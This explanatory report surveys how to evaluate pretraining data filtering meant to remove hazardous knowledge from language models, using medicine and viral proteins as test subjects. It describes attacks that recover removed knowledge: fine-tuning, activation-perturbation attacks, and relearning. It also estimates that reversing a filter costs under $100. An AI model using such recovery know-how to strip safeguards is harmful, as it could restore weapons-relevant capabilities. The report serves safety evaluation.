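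Filtering out medicine requires a different boundary from filtering out hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford defined medicine mainly by the topics of medical exams. Their definition includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology, virology and immunology, but leaves out epidemiology, psychiatry and non-medical genetics. Their filter had to separate this large block from biology. A filter for hazardous knowledge has to remove a small part of virology and keep the rest, along with immunology and most of medicine. The medical filter removed entirely the subjects that a hazardous-knowledge filter most needs to keep, so the medical test cannot show whether a filter can remove only the hazardous part.

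Narrower targets may be harder to filter out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better when developers apply it to broad domains of knowledge than to narrower behaviours. Weapons-related biology is a domain of knowledge, but a much narrower one than medicine, so results in medicine may overstate how well filtering would work on it.

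Medical text is also easier to label. Rathi and Radford used a published tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, and found 600 related to medicine. They marked tokens that strongly activated several of these features and trained their classifier on those labels. They caution that in harder domains such features may not be varied enough to label tokens accurately. Chen and colleagues, working on weapons, had no labelled documents, so they generated synthetic ones.

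Worse labels could change which filter is best. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They also trained classifiers on labels from a weaker classifier. The token classifiers became more accurate than the weaker classifier, but the document classifiers did not. Token filtering may therefore have a larger or smaller advantage in a subject where good labels are scarce than it has in medicine.

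Roland and colleagues give a small example of a ranking that did not carry over from children's stories to technical subjects. One of their comparison methods trains a model without the sensitive subjects, then adds a small set of extra parameters for each subject. On children's stories, this method's loss on the general topics matched the unfiltered model's after 84% of its training, while real filtering matched it after 96%. On the four technical subjects, the two methods were about equal. The technical experiment also used larger models and different settings, so the subject may not be the reason. But anyone who had tested only on the stories would have rejected a method that did well on the more realistic data.

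Even within one subject, the effect of filtering can vary widely. When the protein team removed all viral proteins from the training data of its largest model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the total loss in performance. The unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best, so performance on them had the most room to fall. Across the models, the effect was largest for human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. A developer who looked only at the average for viral proteins could overestimate the filter's effect on the viruses of most concern.

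None of these studies compared the same filters on a substitute subject and a hazardous one in the same models. A developer could do this by applying several filters separately to medicine and to weapons-related biology, then checking whether they rank in the same order. The models would need to be large enough for the control to score well above chance in both subjects, such as the 6.9 billion parameter models used by O'Brien and colleagues. The experiment would be expensive, but if the ranking held, developers would have a much better reason to trust cheap tests in medicine. Glarou and Jaggi say their results do not establish that the trends they found extend to genuinely hazardous capabilities or to other domains.

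### Knowing facts and being able to use them

A filter is meant to stop a model from helping someone do something dangerous, and facts are only part of that help. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, whereas an ideal filter would remove the text that makes a model better at medical tasks. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, could produce some basic French even though its training data was English documents with occasional scraps of French. A classifier that judged whole documents by their main subject would have let those scraps through.

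A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which models inferred general facts from information scattered across their training data. It treats as an open question whether models could gain dangerous capabilities this way from text that passed a filter. Small models are probably worse at such inference than large ones, so tests on small models could miss this problem whatever substitute subject they use.

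Most tests of substitute domains measure knowledge. Rathi and Radford went somewhat further by having their largest models answer health questions that people commonly search for. Another language model graded the answers for relevance, coherence and correctness. This is closer to how people use a model than a multiple-choice exam is, but explaining a treatment is still easier than treating a patient. The protein team states that its tests measure capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind.

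A knowledge test may therefore not be enough to choose between filters. One medical filter might remove mostly drug names and another mostly examples of how doctors reach a diagnosis. Both filtered models could get the same exam score even if only one could still reason through a patient's symptoms.

Rathi and Radford would like tests that measure capabilities in small models. They say existing tests either require abilities that appear only in large models or concentrate on knowledge. One possible substitute is a simple skill, such as calculating the slope between two points. Gu and colleagues replaced every document containing the word "slope" in a collection of mathematical text with worked examples of this calculation. Models with 70 million parameters learned to do it on new points once the collection made up a large enough share of the training data. A developer could remove the worked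 examples and check whether the skill disappeared. However, this skill is much simpler than any that worry developers, and the models learned it from clean demonstrations, which a filter would find far more easily than hints scattered across ordinary documents.

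## Measuring knowledge that benchmark scores miss

Even in medicine, which small models can learn, their exam scores were too low to show whether filtering had worked. This is partly because a multiple-choice score depends only on which option the model ranks first. If training moves the correct answer from last place to a close second, the score stays the same. Finer measures can detect such changes, but they can also reflect things other than knowledge.

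### How a model can learn while its accuracy stays at chance

Suppose a filtered model has no knowledge of a subject. On each four-option question, it assigns a probability of 40% to one option and 20% to each of the others, and the most probable option is correct a quarter of the time. Its accuracy and the average probability it assigns to the correct answer are then both 25%.

The unfiltered control has learned a little, enough to raise the probability of the correct answer by 10 percentage points on every question. Where the favourite was already right, its probability rises to 50%. On the other questions, the correct answer rises from 20% to 30%, taking the 10 points from the two remaining options, while the wrong favourite stays at 40%. The control still picks the same option on every question, so its accuracy is also 25%. But the average probability of the correct answer has risen to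 35%, and the average of −ln *p* has fallen from 1.44 to 1.08.

On a real test, the model would assign nearly equal probabilities to the top answers on some questions. A little knowledge would be enough to switch some of its choices to the correct answer, so accuracy would rise slightly. Detecting such a small rise takes thousands of questions, whereas the probabilities can shift on every question.

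Similar arithmetic underlies a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps come from the researcher's choice of measure. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If per-token accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the success rate rises from 0.6% to 35%, so steady improvement looks sudden. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when the team replotted the results with continuous measures such as cross-entropy.

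But a continuous measure can also have a floor. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). Like accuracy, both measures began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Gu and colleagues' results on invented biographies, where loss and accuracy jumped together, also suggest that continuous measures can have floors. A developer who switches to a continuous measure still has to check that the control does better on it than a model that knows nothing.

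*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether such a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model's training went. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using a continuous score, varying the prompts, and analyzing easy and hard questions separately, because mixing them can hide gradual progress. The last suggestion is useful for small proxy models, which probably learn the easiest questions first. The developer should use a different model to identify those questions, because choosing the ones the control happened to get right would inflate the control's apparent knowledge.

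### Loss on text about the subject

The simplest measure is loss on held-out text from the forget domain, which the developer computes for both models and compares. A single document provides hundreds or thousands of predictions, and the model doesn't need to know how to answer exam questions. Rathi and Radford could therefore use loss for all their models, down to 61 million parameters.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, loss also showed a difference earlier than other measures. The table compares the unfiltered models with models trained without any viral proteins. Besides loss, the team measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with their effects in laboratory experiments. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect ranking.

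| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The rise in loss was statistically significant at every size, but the fall in correlation was significant only at 650 million parameters and above. Loss therefore gave a signal in much smaller models, although the result at 8 million parameters could come from variation between training runs. The team trained each model only once, so the significance test covers only variation between the 5,161 viral sequences. On non-viral proteins, the loss of the filtered and unfiltered models differed by up to 0.008 in either direction, which is more than the 0.006 gap at 8 million parameters. The gap at 35 million parameters is more than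 twice as large as those differences.

Roland and colleagues suggest that filtering has little effect on a small model's loss because most of what the model learns about any subject is the general structure of language, which it can still learn from the remaining text. In their explanation, only larger models learn enough specialist material for its absence to raise the loss much.

Averaging the loss over all tokens shrinks the gap further. In example sentences that Roland and colleagues chose, removing a subject raised the loss mainly on specialist terms such as "fission" and barely on grammar and ordinary words. If a tenth of the tokens depend on the subject and filtering raises their loss by 0.5, the average rises by only 0.05. Scoring only the relevant tokens can give a clearer signal. Rathi and Radford did this by removing unrelated tokens from their test sets.

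### Turning a gap in loss into compute

The size of a 0.3 rise in loss is hard to judge. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small gap can correspond to a large difference in training compute. Rathi and Radford therefore convert the gap into a compute slowdown, which is the filtered model's training compute divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on the forget domain.

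They train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot loss against compute, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to a power law:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *α* describe the line. If the filtered model's loss is *L*_f, the unfiltered model reaches the same loss with this much compute:

*C*_match = (*a* / *L*_f)^(1/*α*)

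The slowdown is the filtered model's compute divided by *C*_match. When the filtered model and its control have the same compute, *a* cancels out and only the two losses and the exponent remain:

slowdown = (*L*_f / *L*_control)^(1/*α*)

For example, suppose the baseline loss is 3.0 × *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute as a fraction of the full training budget. The control uses the full budget, so its loss is 3.0. If the filtered model's loss is 3.3, the slowdown is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, so an unfiltered model would need only 15% of the budget to do as well. If the exponent were 0.1 instead of 0.05, the slowdown for the same two losses would be 1.1^10, or about 2.6. The same loss gap can therefore correspond to different slowdowns in two subjects, so each subject needs its own baseline curve.

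The conversion also magnifies errors. With an exponent of 0.05, a 1% error in the filtered model's loss changes the slowdown by 22%. Large slowdowns also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. No model can predict text perfectly, so suppose 1.5 of the control's loss of 3.0 can never be eliminated. The curve 1.5 + 1.5 × *C*^(−0.1) has the same height and slope at the control's budget as the curve with exponent 0.05. It gives a slowdown of 6.2 instead of 6.7 at a filtered loss of 3.3, and 165 instead of 315 at a filtered loss of 4.0.

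Rathi and Radford draw straight lines between their measured points instead of choosing a formula, which works as long as the filtered model's loss is within the range of the unfiltered models' losses. They report a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold for the largest model, but compute varies only 870-fold between the 61-million and 1.8-billion-parameter models, so the figure seems to depend on extending the line past the measured points.

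Roland and colleagues use a related measure, the compute ratio, which needs only one control. They evaluate the control about 100 times during its training and fit a curve for each subject:

*L*(*s*) = *A* × (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*)

Here *s* is the number of training steps, and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are fitted to the measurements. Turning the formula around gives the step at which the control reached any particular loss *ℓ*:

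*s*(*ℓ*) = (*A* / *ℓ*)^(1/*α*) − *s*₀

The compute ratio is then

compute ratio = *s*(filtered model's loss) / *s*(control's final loss)

A ratio of 1 means filtering made no difference, and 0.5 means the filtered model predicts the subject only as well as the control did halfway through training. The team also estimates the control's number of steps from its final loss using the curve, instead of using the actual number, so that errors in the fit partly cancel. In their 26-million-parameter models of children's stories, filtering out stories about deadlines left a ratio of 0.65 on such stories.

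A compute ratio of 0.65 implies a slowdown of about 1.5-fold (1/0.65), but this is not quite the slowdown Rathi and Radford measure. They compare the filtered model with smaller, fully trained models, whereas the compute ratio compares it with a partly trained model of the same size. Figures from the two methods should not go in the same ranking.

The ratio can also change when nothing has been removed. Roland and colleagues trained two unfiltered 200-million-parameter models that differed in how the software combined batches of text before each update. One had a ratio of 0.76 relative to the other on the specialist subjects. They trained each model once, so part of the difference may be chance, but it is large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a successful filter. A control has to match the filtered model in these training details as well as in size and training budget.

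### Vocabulary, format and knowledge

Filtering directly affects how well a model predicts tokens, which is what loss measures. A token-filtered model that sees medical tokens but never trains to predict them will predict them badly, whether or not it has learned some medicine from reading them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this gives their method an advantage on loss, which is why they also tested their largest models with exams and open questions.

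Some of the gap may be due to vocabulary. A model could have learned what a heart attack is and still give a low probability to "myocardial infarction" because the term was rare in its training data. Unfamiliar formats can also raise the loss, for example if the filter removes most of the scientific papers. The existing controls, such as the general papers that Roland and colleagues kept in the training data, deal mainly with format. Rathi and Radford's test on biology papers also helps control for format, since a model that had merely seen few scientific papers should do worse on biology papers too. But biology papers contain few of the medical terms that the filter removed, so the test can't measure how much of the gap is due to vocabulary.

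A high loss doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, either. When Rathi and Radford applied Li and colleagues' unlearning method to a finished model, its loss on medical text rose to three times that of a model trained with medical tokens removed. A few steps of fine-tuning reversed much of that rise, and the unlearned model was easier to restore than the one trained without those tokens.

Two models with equal losses can also differ in what they can do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss) that behaved very differently on later tasks when the text differed from their training data. Roland and colleagues call loss a strong predictor of performance on other tasks but accept that it may not give a complete picture.

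### The probability of the correct answer

Comparing the probability of the correct answer with those of the wrong ones removes much of the vocabulary problem, since wrong answers on a medical exam also contain medical terms. This comparison is essential because the raw probability of the correct answer can rise without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a filtered model gives each of four technical answers a probability of 0.1%, while the control, trained on more uses of the terms, gives each 1%. The correct answer is ten times more probable in the control, although neither model gives it a higher probability than the wrong answers. Dividing its probability by the total for all four options gives 25% in both cases.

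A model that knows nothing averages 25% on this normalised probability in a four-option test, however confident it is, provided that shortcuts such as answer length don't reveal the answer. The Brier score and the average of −ln *p* have no such fixed chance level because they also penalise confident mistakes. The ignorant model in the example above, which always gave one option 40%, would have a Brier score of 0.78, while an equally ignorant model that gave every option 25% would score 0.75 (lower is better). A filter that changed only the model's confidence could therefore seem to have changed its knowledge.

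How small a model can be and still show its knowledge depends on the format of the test. If the model must answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, it first has to learn to match letters to options. This may take separate training, as it did for Rathi and Radford's largest models. Before that training, the probabilities those models assigned to the letters A, B, C and D would probably have missed much of their knowledge.

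### Scoring each answer separately

Cloze scoring, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their second question set, scores each answer on its own, so the model doesn't have to choose a letter. Rathi and Radford used it on their 1.8-billion-parameter models without fine-tuning them on questions. The filtered models scored around chance in medicine and generally matched the control in other subjects, as they had on the ordinary exams.

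Cloze questions are harder because the model can't compare the options, so the control has a smaller margin above chance. But in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, filtering removed nearly all of that margin, compared with about half on the cleaned multiple-choice questions. By Wang's rule for paired questions, the cloze drop is about eight standard errors, while the mixed filter's drop on the multiple-choice test is fewer than six. The cloze test separated the models more clearly, but only because the control, with 6.9 billion parameters, was strong enough to score above chance on it.

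Question format can change which method looks best. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more on multiple-choice questions, while filtering lowered them slightly more on cloze questions. The team also attacked the models by searching for changes to their internal activity that would make them answer correctly. These attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not cloze questions. The team suspects the attacks taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

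A cloze score at chance doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because a model that can't produce a fact may still pick it out of a list. Cloze scoring also brings back part of the vocabulary problem. A model may spread its probability over several wordings of the correct answer, and the test counts only one. If the official answer is "myocardial infarction" and the wrong answers are common phrases, a model that would have answered "heart attack" loses the point.

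For small models, it makes sense to record the probabilities of all four answers as well as the model's choice, because the average probability of the correct answer can rise even when that answer rarely ranks first, as in the example with 25% accuracy. The same model run provides both measures, so this takes almost no extra compute.

### Exams and free answers at 1.8 billion parameters

Rathi and Radford gave their largest models ordinary exams, including MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, from the American medical licensing exam. After the fine-tuning on general questions, the control scored well above the filtered models, which were around chance on both. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

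These results confirm that the rise in loss went along with a real fall in exam performance. But they say little about which filter was better. On MedMCQA, document filtering and token filtering both left the model near chance, so any difference between them was hidden. On loss, document filtering gave a slowdown of only about 30, far below the figure for token removal. An exam can thus reach its floor because the filters work well, even when the control has plenty of headroom. (The token-filtered models did score lower than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and on the medical parts of MMLU.)

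Free-response questions test whether a model can produce the knowledge without answer choices. The team fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on 460,000 conversations before asking them the health questions. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers 10 times less correct and 4 times less relevant and coherent. The chart's caption gives a reduction of up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. Document filtering had a milder effect.

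The disagreement between a tenfold and a twentyfold fall matters less than it seems, because such ratios are unstable when few answers are correct. If a control answered 40% of questions correctly, a tenfold fall would leave 4% and a twentyfold fall 2%, so the model would have lost most of its ability to answer in either case. As with relative scores near chance, the raw figures are safer to use than the ratios.

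The models' answers contain mistakes that an exam score would not show. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the control model described symptoms and how long they last. All three filtered models took "cold" to refer to temperature. The one that saw medical tokens in its context during training, but was not trained to predict them, replied that Covid is typically associated with temperatures below 0°C.

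A model may also answer wrongly because it writes poorly, for example by repeating itself or wandering off the question. To check for this, the team asked the models 3,000 similarly phrased general questions with no medical content. Filtering made those answers only very slightly worse, so the models could still hold a conversation. Fine-tuning on a larger set of 1.1 million conversations made answers to both kinds of question less coherent.

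Free-response tests work only if the control model can write coherent and fairly accurate answers, which most small proxies, including Rathi and Radford's smaller models, cannot do.

### Probing a model's internal activity

A linear probe tests whether information is present inside a model even if it doesn't appear in the model's output. The researcher leaves the model unchanged and records the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researcher then trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from a weighted sum of those numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new text, the information must have been present in a form that is easy to read out.

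Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. Probes on models trained on filtered data did almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as models grew. This result alone does not show that filtering failed, because recognising medical text requires very little medical knowledge, much as a person who speaks no Hungarian can often tell that a page is in Hungarian. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate tokens they trained on from tokens they did not. Because these models can recognise medical text, developers can still teach them to refuse medical questions.

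The result was different when the team trained probes to make a finer distinction, between neurology papers and infectious disease papers, on models with 61 million parameters. Token-filtered models did substantially worse than the control and the document-filtered model, although all of them could still tell both kinds of paper from non-medical text. Probing therefore detected an effect of filtering in the smallest models of the series, where exams had shown none. To do so, the probe had to test for a property that a model can learn only from the removed material. Telling two branches of medicine apart still requires far less knowledge than treating a patient, and it may again depend partly on vocabulary.

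The protein team used a probe for a harder task, predicting which amino acids in a protein touch once it has folded. The probe looked at pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain. Its inputs were the model's attention weights, which describe how much the model draws on one position when it processes another. For a protein with 300 amino acids, the team took the 300 pairs that the probe rated most likely to touch and counted how many did. They tested 1,403 viral proteins and the same number of non-viral proteins of similar length.

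Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered precision on the viral test proteins by 1.58 percentage points at 150 million parameters, 1.70 at 650 million and 2.80 at 3 billion. Precision did not fall materially in the two models below 150 million parameters. On non-viral proteins, precision rose by 0.73 points at 650 million parameters and 0.60 at 3 billion, so the filter had not damaged the models in general. The result supports the loss measurements with a task that filtering does not act on directly. However, the falls are small, and detecting them took larger models than detecting the effect on loss.

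The probe's results also differed between broad and narrow filters. At 650 million parameters, removing only proteins from virus families that infect humans lowered precision on viral proteins by 0.41 points. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms lowered it by 3.60 points. Across the four filters, precision on non-viral proteins changed by between −0.57 and +0.73 points, so the broadest filter's effect is clearly larger than this variation and the narrowest filter's is not. As with loss, each figure comes from a single training run.

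The team trained the probe on just 20 proteins, none of them viral. This kept the probe from learning about viral proteins during its own training, which could have hidden gaps in the filtered model's knowledge. But it also limits the probe to information that the model stores the same way for viral and non-viral proteins. If a filtered model represented viral proteins differently, the probe's precision would fall even though the model still held some of the information.

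## Retraining on the removed material to see how fast knowledge returns

Exams and probes can both miss knowledge that a model holds in an unusual form. Li and colleagues used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) to suppress hazardous knowledge in finished models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note for example that probes find little in models treated with RMU, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge.

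In a recovery test, the developer fine-tunes the filtered model on text from the forget domain. The developer scores the model before fine-tuning and at intervals until it does as well as the unfiltered control. The result is the number of tokens, steps or operations this takes.

If a model still holds the knowledge but fails to use it, a few steps of retraining may bring it back. A model that never learned the subject has to learn it from the new text, which should take longer. If anyone can download the model, the amount of retraining needed also indicates how much fine-tuning an attacker would have to do.

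### Fine-tuning also teaches

Retraining on the removed material teaches the subject to any model, whether or not it had hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that if a filtered model matches the control after 500 steps, there is no baseline for deciding whether 500 is few or many. The number of steps also depends on the fine-tuning settings, and poorly chosen settings can make hidden knowledge look absent. Rathi and Radford therefore tried several settings for each model and used the one that reached the control's loss in the fewest steps.

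In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removing viral proteins from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model lowered its precision on the folding task by 1.70 percentage points. After fine-tuning on viral proteins, the model scored 1.87 points above the unfiltered control, so it had learned more from fine-tuning than it had lost through filtering.

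Fine-tuning can raise a model's scores even when the training text is false. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers to contain errors, hoping that training on them would further suppress hazardous knowledge. Fine-tuning on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

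Fine-tuning the control on the same data helps to separate recovery from ordinary learning. The protein team fine-tuned its filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. The model's correlation on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original control. But the same fine-tuning also improved the control, so the gap between the two fine-tuned models was 0.091, only about a fifth smaller than the original gap of about 0.116.

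### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test in which the fine-tuning text can't teach the answers. They wanted to know whether unlearning removes information or only hides it, and they define removal as

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the answer to a question, *θ* is the model's parameters after training, and *U*(*θ*) is the parameters after unlearning. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is gone, the parameters after unlearning would be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year was correct. A perfect filter meets this definition because the answer never reaches the parameters, but real filters miss documents.

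Researchers can estimate what remains by collecting facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as the years of unrelated events, and splitting them at random into two sets. They fine-tune the unlearned model on one set and test it on the other. The fine-tuning can undo a general tendency to withhold answers, but it can't teach the test facts. If the model then answers the test questions correctly, the information must have remained in it after unlearning.

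The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods, including RMU. Each dataset had 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The authors also fine-tuned the original model in the same way and calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after fine-tuning

Most of the information about facts learned in pretraining was still in the model after unlearning. For these facts, the rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

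As a check, the same fine-tuning was run on invented people's birthdays with a model that had never seen them. The best accuracy was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. Some of that difference is probably luck, because 31.2% is the best result from many runs and checkpoints.

The recovery rate also has a floor effect because it divides raw accuracies without subtracting chance. If a small control scores 27% after fine-tuning and a filtered model with no knowledge scores 25%, the level expected by chance, the recovery rate is 93%. A developer might conclude that the filter had removed almost nothing. Dividing the margins above chance gives the correct answer, zero, although the result would be very noisy because the control is only two points above chance. Deeb and Roger report uncertainty of up to 5.5 points in their accuracies, even after combining two runs.

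A developer also can't get around the problem by teaching a small model facts through fine-tuning and then removing them. In a test of this with the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Facts taught by fine-tuning seem easier to erase than facts learned in pretraining, so this shortcut would make a removal method look better than it is.

The test also needs facts that are independent of each other. These are hard to find in a subject where one principle answers many questions, and the authors say the test would be hard to set up for a skill such as coding. A model could also store each hidden fact in a different part of its parameters, in which case fine-tuning on some facts might not reveal the others.

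Later work also gives reason for caution about ordinary recovery tests. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) presents evidence that fine-tuning can add information to a model, and that the result depends heavily on whether the data is in the form of exam questions or running text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that fine-tuning an unlearned model on harmless text can restore the target facts even when the text omits them, and attributes this to syntax. A recovery test should therefore include a run on unrelated text. If the score rises there too, the knowledge was probably suppressed rather than removed.

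A model trained from scratch without the material can also provide the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares unlearned models with models retrained this way. Unlearned models that seemed to have forgotten the material still differed internally from the retrained models more than the retrained models differed from each other, and these remnants of the material sped up its recovery.

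### The 6.9-billion-parameter experiment

O'Brien and colleagues ran a longer recovery test on hazardous knowledge than any they could find in the literature. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on scientific text related to the WMDP biology questions for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens). They ran the test four times, twice updating all the parameters and twice training only a small set of added ones.

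The comparison models were versions of the unfiltered model trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on hazardous text. One was also trained to withstand deliberate disturbances to that activity. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these safeguards did. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the relevant passage.

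The team also fine-tuned the models on unrelated text from Wikipedia. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that circuit breaking had only suppressed it.

The protein team concludes that undoing the filter would cost less than $100. It estimates that one of these fine-tuning runs would take about 10 hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor, or $50 at $5 an hour. The standard formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, supports the time estimate. For 6.9 billion parameters and 305 million tokens, it gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take roughly 10 hours at typical efficiency.

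The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. It also covers only a run as long as the one O'Brien and colleagues tested, after which the filtered models were still behind the control. Full recovery would therefore cost somewhat more, though the experiment can't show how much. Still, 305 million tokens is only 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, so filtering can be cheap to reverse even when it is far more durable than the alternatives.

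### Recovery as a way to compare filters

Rathi and Radford's recovery test showed differences between their filters that one of the medical exams did not. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to match the control's loss. The table scales these counts so that the RMU model, made by unlearning medicine from the unfiltered model, has a value of 1.

| Method, at 1.8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning tokens needed, relative to RMU |
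|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens left as context | 3 |
| Token filtering, medical tokens replaced | 13 |

Recovery thus took almost nine times as much fine-tuning after replacing medical tokens as after removing documents. RMU came last, even though its loss of 10.73 on medical text before fine-tuning was by far the highest. A model that assigned equal probability to each of its roughly 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of about 11.5. The RMU model did almost that badly on medical papers, even on common words, so its high loss mostly reflected disruption that fine-tuning could quickly repair.

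Part of the advantage of replacing tokens may come from vocabulary, since the model has to learn to use the medical terms before its loss can match the control's. Testing recovery on exam questions as well as loss would show how much this matters. The choice of test may also help explain why document filtering beat unlearning by a factor of only 1.5 here but by more than ten in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, which measured accuracy on questions, though the subjects and unlearning methods also differed.

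The protein experiments give some support for using loss to measure recovery. After fine-tuning restored the 3-billion-parameter model's loss on viral proteins, the protein team trained it to predict mutation effects. Its correlation on viral proteins ended within 0.001 of the control's, while the correlation for the filtered model that skipped the recovery step ended 0.063 below the control's.

A larger rise in loss after filtering does not always mean that the model needs more compute to recover. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss most on proteins from human-infecting viruses that are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. The model recovered on these by the first checkpoint, using at most 0.6 exaFLOPs of compute (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). For unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, the initial rise was much smaller, yet recovery took 4.1 to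 4.6 exaFLOPs. A large rise in loss can evidently be reversed quickly if the missing material is easy to learn.

### Giving every model the same small dose

Roland and colleagues fixed the amount of fine-tuning and measured how much knowledge came back. They trained every model on 512 sequences from each removed subject, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes. They kept the lowest loss on held-out text and converted it to a compute ratio, where 1 means the model matches the unfiltered control.

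Retraining on the removed material gave a clear result even in the 26-million-parameter models trained on children's stories, which received less retraining (128 sequences and 75 steps). The comparison used MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the removed topics.

| Method | Compute ratio before fine-tuning | After | Share of the gap closed |
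|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM, with the removed topics' blocks switched off | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |

The unlearned model recovered almost completely, while the filtered one closed less than half the gap. These results are averages over three training runs, and the difference after fine-tuning is about twice MaxEnt's margin of error. Retraining a small model can therefore distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, at least for topics this simple.

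Recovery is harder to compare across model sizes. In the series from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning restored much of the removed knowledge in the smallest filtered models and very little in the largest. But larger models also had more training data, so the same fine-tuning dose was a much smaller part of what the control had seen. The lower recovery therefore doesn't necessarily mean that filtering was more durable in larger models.

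| Parameters | Tokens per subject in the control's training data | The 512 sequences as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 250 million | 0.2% |

At 50 million parameters, the dose contained more than a fifth as much specialist text as the control's entire training set, and the model could be trained on it 200 times. Retraining on that scale is closer to teaching the subject than to testing whether any knowledge of it remains. Roland and colleagues expected the trend for this reason and describe the fixed dose as a model of a limited attacker. A dose set at a constant share of the removed text would be fairer for judging a filter on small models.

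### The recovery test's own floor

When a filter has barely changed a small model, there is almost nothing to recover, so recovery takes almost no retraining whatever the filter's quality. The protein models are a clear example. The protein team fine-tuned them for 5,000 steps of 262,144 tokens each and scored most of them every 500 steps. The table gives the amount of retraining needed to match the control's loss on proteins from viruses that infect bacteria and from unclassified viruses. The token counts are calculated from the reported compute.

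| Parameters | Fine-tuning tokens | Compute in exaFLOPs | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | under 131 million | under 0.04 | under 0.04% |
| 35 million | under 131 million | under 0.04 | under 0.04% |
| 150 million | 260–390 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.08–0.13% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 4.1–4.6 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% |

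The costs are ranges because recovery happened between two checkpoints. At 3 billion parameters, the team estimates 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79. The two smallest models had already recovered by the first checkpoint, so two filters of very different quality could have given the same result.

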